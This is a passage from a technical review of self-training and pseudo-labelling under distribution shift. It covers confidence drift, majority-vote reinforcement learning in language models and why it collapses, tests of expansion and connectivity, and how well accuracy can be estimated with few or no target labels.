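| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Two rounds of self-training work best, and after five the model is worse than it was at the start. If the signal is spread over several directions, the weaker ones disappear first, so strong features can survive many rounds while rarer or subtler ones are lost.

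Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first network on 10,000 images, some with randomly corrupted labels. Each of four students then trained from scratch on a fresh subset that its predecessor had labelled. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% corrupted, it fell in all four rounds, as the theory predicts when there is more noise to remove. Both the data and the errors differ from those under distribution shift, where mistakes tend to be systematic and there is no reason to expect repeated fitting to remove them as it removes noise.

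### Why confidence stops tracking accuracy

Distribution shift can move inputs well past the source boundary onto the wrong side, so a classifier can be far more confident than accurate. Each round of self-training raises its confidence in both right and wrong answers, so a fixed confidence threshold lets more and more mistakes through.

Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, rely on relative rather than absolute confidence. Earlier work found that more confident predictions still tend to be more accurate under shift, even when the confidence values are far too high. Their method, AnCon, keeps a record of past hard predictions for each input, adding a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a running average of the model's confidence at the time. AnCon then mixes this record, called the temporal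 ensemble, into the next pseudo-label with a weight of 0.3.

Suppose a photo has five recorded predictions, four of "bus" and then one of "truck", which is also the current prediction. In their experiments, Joo and Klabjan add up the recorded votes without rescaling them, so the older answer, "bus", wins with 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 against 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 for "truck". If the ensemble's weights summed to 1, "truck" would get 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and "bus" 0.24, so the history could soften the current label but never overturn it.

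Theorem 3.1 of the paper limits how often the ensemble's leading class is wrong. Let Q be the number of recorded predictions for an input and a their average probability of being correct. If a is above one half,

probability of a wrong label ≤ exp(−(Q/2)·(2a − 1 − ln 2a)).

For a = 0.7, the bound is 53% with 20 recorded predictions and about 4% with 100. The theorem assumes that mistakes in different rounds are independent, which is a strong assumption. Successive versions of one network usually make the same mistake on the same photo, and combining a hundred nearly identical predictions is little better than using one. If the confident predictions for an input are mostly wrong, the ensemble preserves the mistake.

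A second theorem shows that, for linear models, the smoothed labels can tighten a bound on the student's loss. They reduce the term for noise in the gradient steps but don't change the term for wrong pseudo-labels in any given round. The ideal mixing weight depends on the best possible model, which is unknown in practice.

The paper reports gains of 8% under domain shifts and 16% under image corruptions. The 8% appears to be the average relative reduction in error over three benchmarks, and the gains in accuracy are smaller:

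| Benchmark | Self-training | With AnCon |
|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Office-Home | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| VisDA | 67.8% | 71.1% |

An older method that penalises departures from earlier predictions, regardless of how confident those predictions were, reached 71.9% on VisDA after the researchers tuned it for that dataset. AnCon used the same settings on every dataset.

The 16% is the average improvement in accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photos. The method helped most where the corruption was worst. Under the strongest level of one type of noise, the unadapted network was 3.0% accurate. Plain self-training reduced this to 0.3%, while AnCon raised it to 22.6%. AnCon also slowed the growth of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

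### Language models that train on their own votes

Since 2025, researchers have applied a similar loop to language models under the name test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each unlabelled problem several times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then rewards the responses that reached this answer, which makes them more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

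Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse majority voting on problems with two possible answers. If the model is right more than half the time on a problem, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as it samples more answers, and if it is right less than half the time, the chance of a correct majority does. With 31 samples, a model that is right 60% of the time produces a correct pseudo-label about 87% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time does so about 13% of the time. More votes therefore make the label more stable but not necessarily more accurate. When there are many possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common, so being right 30% of the time may be enough if the wrong answers are scattered.

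When the majority vote is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more frequent, so that answer wins the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Self-training on majority votes is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where extra training would be most useful.

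*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. All of them sharpen the model's initial preferences. With every method, accuracy rose at first and later fell, and when it fell depended mainly on the initial model rather than on engineering choices. Training worked when the model's initial confidence matched its correctness and failed badly when it did not. The fall can't be detected from the reward, because the reward rises as the model's answers become more consistent, whether or not they are correct.

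### Why training on more problems can cause collapse

In the extreme case, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Sharpening each problem separately cannot explain this, because the most likely answer initially differs between problems. It also cannot explain why He and colleagues found training stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently unstable on 512 or more.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes an explanation based on parameters shared by all the problems, such as a general bias towards one answer. Suppose the model leans towards A on half of the problems and towards B on the other half, and happens to have a slight overall bias towards A. The bias makes the model a little more decided on the problems where it leans towards A and a little less decided on the others. While the model is still undecided on most problems, training on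 the first group then pushes the shared parameters towards A more strongly than training on the second group pushes them towards B, so the bias grows.

Meanwhile, the answer to each problem is settling, which protects it from the shared bias. With more problems, each receives a smaller share of the training, so its answer settles more slowly, but the bias grows just as fast because training on every problem adds to it. In the model, doubling the number of problems squares the factor by which the bias grows. If the bias grows tenfold with 100 problems, it grows a hundredfold with 200 and ten-thousandfold with 400.

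With three sampled answers per problem, the bias grows as long as the model gives its most common answer to the typical problem less than 79% of the time. In the theory, a model that starts above this threshold doesn't collapse, although it still keeps any wrong answers it already favours. Simulations confirmed these predictions. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Predictions of which runs would collapse were less successful, partly because training changed how strongly the problems affected one another. Ding did not test the theory on a full-sized language model.

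These methods are therefore safer on small datasets, where experiments by He and colleagues found that training avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. Other remedies change how votes are weighted. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more weight to answers whose reasoning steps the model was confident about. They report relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC, two sets of competition mathematics problems. This weighting can change which answer wins, but it still relies on the model's own confidence.

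A reward that draws on outside evidence can keep repeated self-training from reinforcing the model's own errors. For tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, He and colleagues had the model verify its solutions instead of voting on them. In early results, the model kept improving without the usual collapse.

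## Can the conditions be checked without target labels?

Most of the conditions cannot be checked without target labels, because they concern the true classes. Unlabelled target data show only the inputs and how a model responds to them.

| Condition | What unlabelled target data show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Input consistency | How often augmentation changes a prediction | Whether the stable predictions are right |
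| Separation | Nothing directly | How often augmentation changes the true class |
| Expansion | Which inputs are neighbours | Whether wrong pseudo-labels have correctly labelled neighbours |
| Connectivity | How much the domains overlap | Whether the overlap joins matching classes |
| No spurious correlation in the target | How common each background is | Whether backgrounds go with labels |
| Small steps between domains | Distances between unlabelled distributions | Whether the closest pairing keeps classes together |
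| Accurate starting classifier | Its confidence and its agreement with other models | Its accuracy |

Low inconsistency implies low error when expansion holds. The general inequality in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* implies that a teacher that is inconsistent on 2% of examples is wrong on at most 2.4% if its mistakes expand sixfold. But a teacher's predictions can be perfectly consistent on a mislabelled cluster with no links to the rest of its class, so low inconsistency is weak evidence of low error until someone has checked expansion.

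### Neighbours in generated images

Wei and colleagues looked for expansion in images from BigGAN, a network that generates photos, because they could search everything it can produce instead of a fixed sample. They trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks. It misclassified 6.26% of new images.

They then took 200 more images per class and gradually adjusted the generator's input to find a similar image that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of the starting images, the search found one within a set distance, equivalent to changing each pixel by an average of 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mistakes therefore make up about 6% of the distribution and their neighbourhood about 20%, a factor of 3.2, which is just above the 3 that Theorem 4.3 requires. The nearest images in a fixed set of 100,000 were much further away, which fits the claim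 that expansion holds for the population and not for a sample.

This tests only the full set of the classifier's mistakes. Expansion also has to hold for smaller groups of mistakes, and one isolated breed could violate it without much effect on the total. The expansion factor also depends on the distance limit, whose odd value of 19.765 suggests that the researchers chose it to give a round 20%. A larger limit would have produced more expansion but also more links between classes, and the researchers checked for such links only by looking at the images.

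Self-training with a consistency penalty then reduced the error to 4.31%. It corrected 67% of the mistakes that the search had found, and a larger share of those close to their starting images. None of these images were in the training data, so the corrections generalised. However, the search had picked images that fool one network, and a retrained network might classify many of them correctly without the influence of neighbouring images. The experiment has no comparison run without the consistency penalty. It also involves no distribution shift, and the generator supplied the true class of every image.

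### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong student learns from a weaker teacher's labels and outperforms the teacher. Their analysis requires only the sets that a trained student could produce to expand, so the condition can be tested on a finite sample.

Within each true class, some examples have correct pseudo-labels, some have wrong ones and some have none. For the student to correct wrong labels, the correctly labelled examples that it gets right need enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. If they make up a share u of the first group, their neighbours must make up more than c·u of the second. Here c compares shares of two different groups, so it can be useful even below 1. A consistent student gets those neighbours right too, which means contradicting their pseudo-labels. In its simpler form, Theorem 4.1 gives

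student error ≤ D + a(1 − 3c/2) + 2a/(1 − 2a) · R,

where a is the teacher's error in that class, D is the student's disagreement with the pseudo-labels and R is the share of examples on which the student is inconsistent.

For examples without pseudo-labels, the analysis requires that those the student gets wrong have neighbours with correct pseudo-labels, and that those it gets right have neighbours with wrong ones. In both cases, a student that is consistent across neighbours must contradict some pseudo-labels. If its total disagreement is small, it cannot be making many mistakes on these examples.

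The test on film reviews, with the teacher that knows only the words "incredible" and "horrible", has three steps:

1. Generate a neighbour for each review by paraphrasing it. A negative review that calls a film an incredible burden has the wrong pseudo-label, and a paraphrase with "horrible" has the right one.
2. Train a student, and count how many of the paraphrases fall in the set it gets right. Comparing this with the size of the set gives an estimate of c.
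3. Repeat with five students trained on different random subsets, and keep the lowest estimate.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Measured c | Calculated limit on student's error | Student's error (worst of five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The calculation correctly separates the class where correction was reliable from positive reviews, where it was not. On positive reviews, the student beat the teacher by two points on average over the five runs, but the runs varied by more than that. The limits are not true upper bounds because they leave out the inconsistency term. For positive reviews, that term is 1.9 times R, so inconsistency on 5% of reviews would add about ten points.

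Five students are also too few to search thoroughly for the worst case, and finding the actual worst set is computationally intractable. The paper proves that a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate, but with its constants and the 768 features used here, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 in c would take hundreds of millions of reviews.

The test also needs true labels to determine which pseudo-labels are wrong. The researchers used a classifier trained on true labels to reject paraphrases that changed a review's sentiment. That classifier was 89.4% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the student, so anyone able to run the test could use the classifier instead of self-training. Lang and colleagues present the test as evidence for the theory, not as a tool for deciding when to self-train.

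*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), by a separate group, applied the same measure to outlining cell nuclei in brain images. The calculated limit was 32%, and the observed error was 17%. This calculation also used ground-truth labels.

Disagreement between student and teacher is easier to measure because it requires no true labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) characterises the student's gain by this disagreement. Relying on it for classification is risky, however. In the film reviews, the student disagreed with the teacher on up to 12% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, yet it gained more on the negative reviews.

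### Connectivity from pseudo-labels

The connectivity test of Shen and colleagues needs target labels to form groups such as butterfly photos. A classifier that only separates source from target doesn't need these labels, but it cannot show whether clock sketches overlap with clock photos or with butterfly photos.

Using pseudo-labels in place of target labels can hide the failure that the test should detect. In the four-node example, when clock sketches have stronger links to butterfly photos than to clock photos, the source-trained probe misclassifies both photos. Grouping the photos by those predictions swaps their labels, so the strongest link between domains appears to join matching classes and the condition seems to hold.

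Random mistakes are less misleading, but mistakes under distribution shift are usually not random. With two equally common classes and 25% of pseudo-labels wrong at random, the apparent difference between same-class and different-class links across domains is half its true size but still has the correct sign.

### Estimating accuracy

The accuracy of the starting classifier matters in most of the theories, and researchers have proposed many ways to estimate it without target labels. Four common ones are:

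- Average confidence uses the model's mean probability for its predicted class as the accuracy estimate.
- Difference of confidences starts from source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between source and target.
- Agreement uses the share of target examples on which two networks, trained with different random seeds, give the same answer.
- A learned threshold is the confidence level at which the share of source examples above it equals source accuracy. The estimate is the share of target examples above the same level.

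In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced the learned threshold and proved that no estimator of target accuracy works for every shift. For an arbitrary classifier, the data identify target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also identify the target labels.

Suppose a screening test is negative for 90% of healthy people and 40% of sick people. Half of the people in the source are healthy, so the test is right 75% of the time and 65% of results are negative. In the target, 80% of results are negative. If only the share of healthy people has changed, accuracy rises to 84%. If instead a positive or negative result is as likely to be correct as before, accuracy falls to 73%. The unlabelled results are the same in both cases. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026),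 estimators commonly make the second assumption, that the rule from input to label is unchanged.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators on 18 sets of shifted images. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is for the harder of two ENTITY-30 test sets.

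| Estimator | All 18 sets | Handwritten digits | ENTITY-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| Agreement of two networks | 14.9 | 25.1 | 15.5 |
| Learned threshold | 8.5 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 | 13.8 | 5.9 |
| FRAP, using CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | 5.5 |

FRAP, the paper's own method, mixes the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP and measures how well the classifier agrees with the mixture. Its average error is the lowest of the methods compared, but using average confidence gives far lower error on the digits. CLIP's knowledge explains only part of FRAP's result, because FRAP's error still averaged 8.1 points when random predictions replaced CLIP's.

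Average confidence is an unreliable estimate of accuracy when a shift leaves the model confident in wrong answers. Joo and Klabjan describe a steady rise in confidence during self-training, so comparing average confidence before and after will usually show an improvement, even if accuracy has collapsed. The error figures in the table are for models trained on source data and may not apply to self-trained ones.

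The learned threshold can still estimate accuracy correctly after some changes in a spurious feature. Suppose the signal adds a uniformly distributed amount between 0 and 2 to the correct class's score, and the background adds 1 when it agrees with the label and subtracts 1 otherwise. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time in the source, 5% of predictions are wrong and 5% of scores lie within 0.5 of zero, so the threshold is 0.5. If agreement falls to 50% in the target, both figures rise to 25% and the estimate is correct. But if the signal also weakens, to between 0 and 1, half of the predictions are wrong and still only 25% of scores lie within 0.5 of zero. The estimated accuracy is then 75%, when the true accuracy is 50%.

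New subpopulations are a particular weakness. In 2022 experiments by Garg and colleagues, one version of the learned threshold was off by about 1 to 5 points on shifts of CIFAR and ImageNet images, but by 7 to 18 points when the target contained subclasses missing from the source. Label propagation seems most promising for these subclass shifts.

Agreement is an unreliable check when networks make the same mistakes. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the errors, agreement above 50% guarantees that the most common answer is right. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, as they always are with two classes, no level of agreement guarantees this. Estimating how concentrated the errors are requires the true answers.

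*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many networks instead of two. Across a range of datasets, agreement on the target was a linear function of agreement on the source, and accuracy followed nearly the same line. Unlabelled data can show whether agreement follows a line, but not whether accuracy follows the same line. The paper does not claim the pattern is universal.

Some theories depend on more than overall accuracy, such as Theorem 4.3, which depends on the teacher's error in its worst class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class and reports accurate class-level estimates. Another method, tested on radar detectors in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), compares predictions with the class mix of the training data. It was less sensitive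 than average confidence to changes in the mix of pseudo-labels, but a real change in the class mix could presumably make its estimates less accurate.

An upper bound on the error would be safer than an estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The more it can disagree, the higher the bound. For the tight clusters rotated by 120 degrees, a linear second classifier can disagree on every target example, so the bound correctly allows for 100% error. The bound also allows for 100% error at 30 degrees, where the true error is zero. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound can be too low if training fails to find the largest disagreement.

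### What a hundred labels add

Suppose someone labels 100 randomly chosen target images, and the source classifier gets 72 of them right. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/100), or 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 81%.

That rules out the worst outcome of a large shift, in which almost every label is wrong, but it does not show whether the error is below the one third that Theorem 4.3 allows. Determining this at 72% accuracy would take about 270 labels, and the theorem applies to each class separately. With ten equally common classes, each has about ten labelled images, and seven correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 40% to 90%.

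Even so, a few labels can match or beat the label-free methods. An estimate from 100 labels is off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 6.5 for the best label-free method in the 2026 comparison. About 30 labels would match that method, and about nine would match average confidence. Labeling randomly chosen target examples also gives an unbiased estimate whatever the shift, as long as the labels are correct.

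The same 100 labeled images are enough to confirm a large gain from self-training, like the 16 points on ENTITY-30, but not a gain of two or three points. If self-training corrects 13 predictions and spoils three, chance is an unlikely explanation. A split at least that uneven would occur only 2% of the time if both kinds of change were equally likely. With seven corrected and three spoiled, the figure is 34%.

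Labelling only the images whose predictions changed is more efficient, because the models before and after self-training have equal accuracy on all the others. Suppose self-training changes 16% of predictions, and 100 labels from that group show that 60 predictions went from wrong to right, 30 went from right to wrong, and 10 were wrong both times. The net gain in accuracy is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8.

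Small groups remain hard to check. A random sample of 100 images contains about five from a group that makes up 5% of the target, and has a 37% chance of containing none from a group that makes up 1%. A hundred labels are also too few to measure expansion or connectivity in any detail.

A few labels can also help to choose settings. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector of AI alignment failures. Using ten labelled items per benchmark to set the detection threshold raised the median F1 score from 0.71 to 0.79, while a label-free correction lowered it. On one group of benchmarks with validated labels, however, fitting the threshold added almost nothing. Accuracy measured on the same labels used to choose a setting is biased upward, so measuring it properly requires a separate labelled sample.
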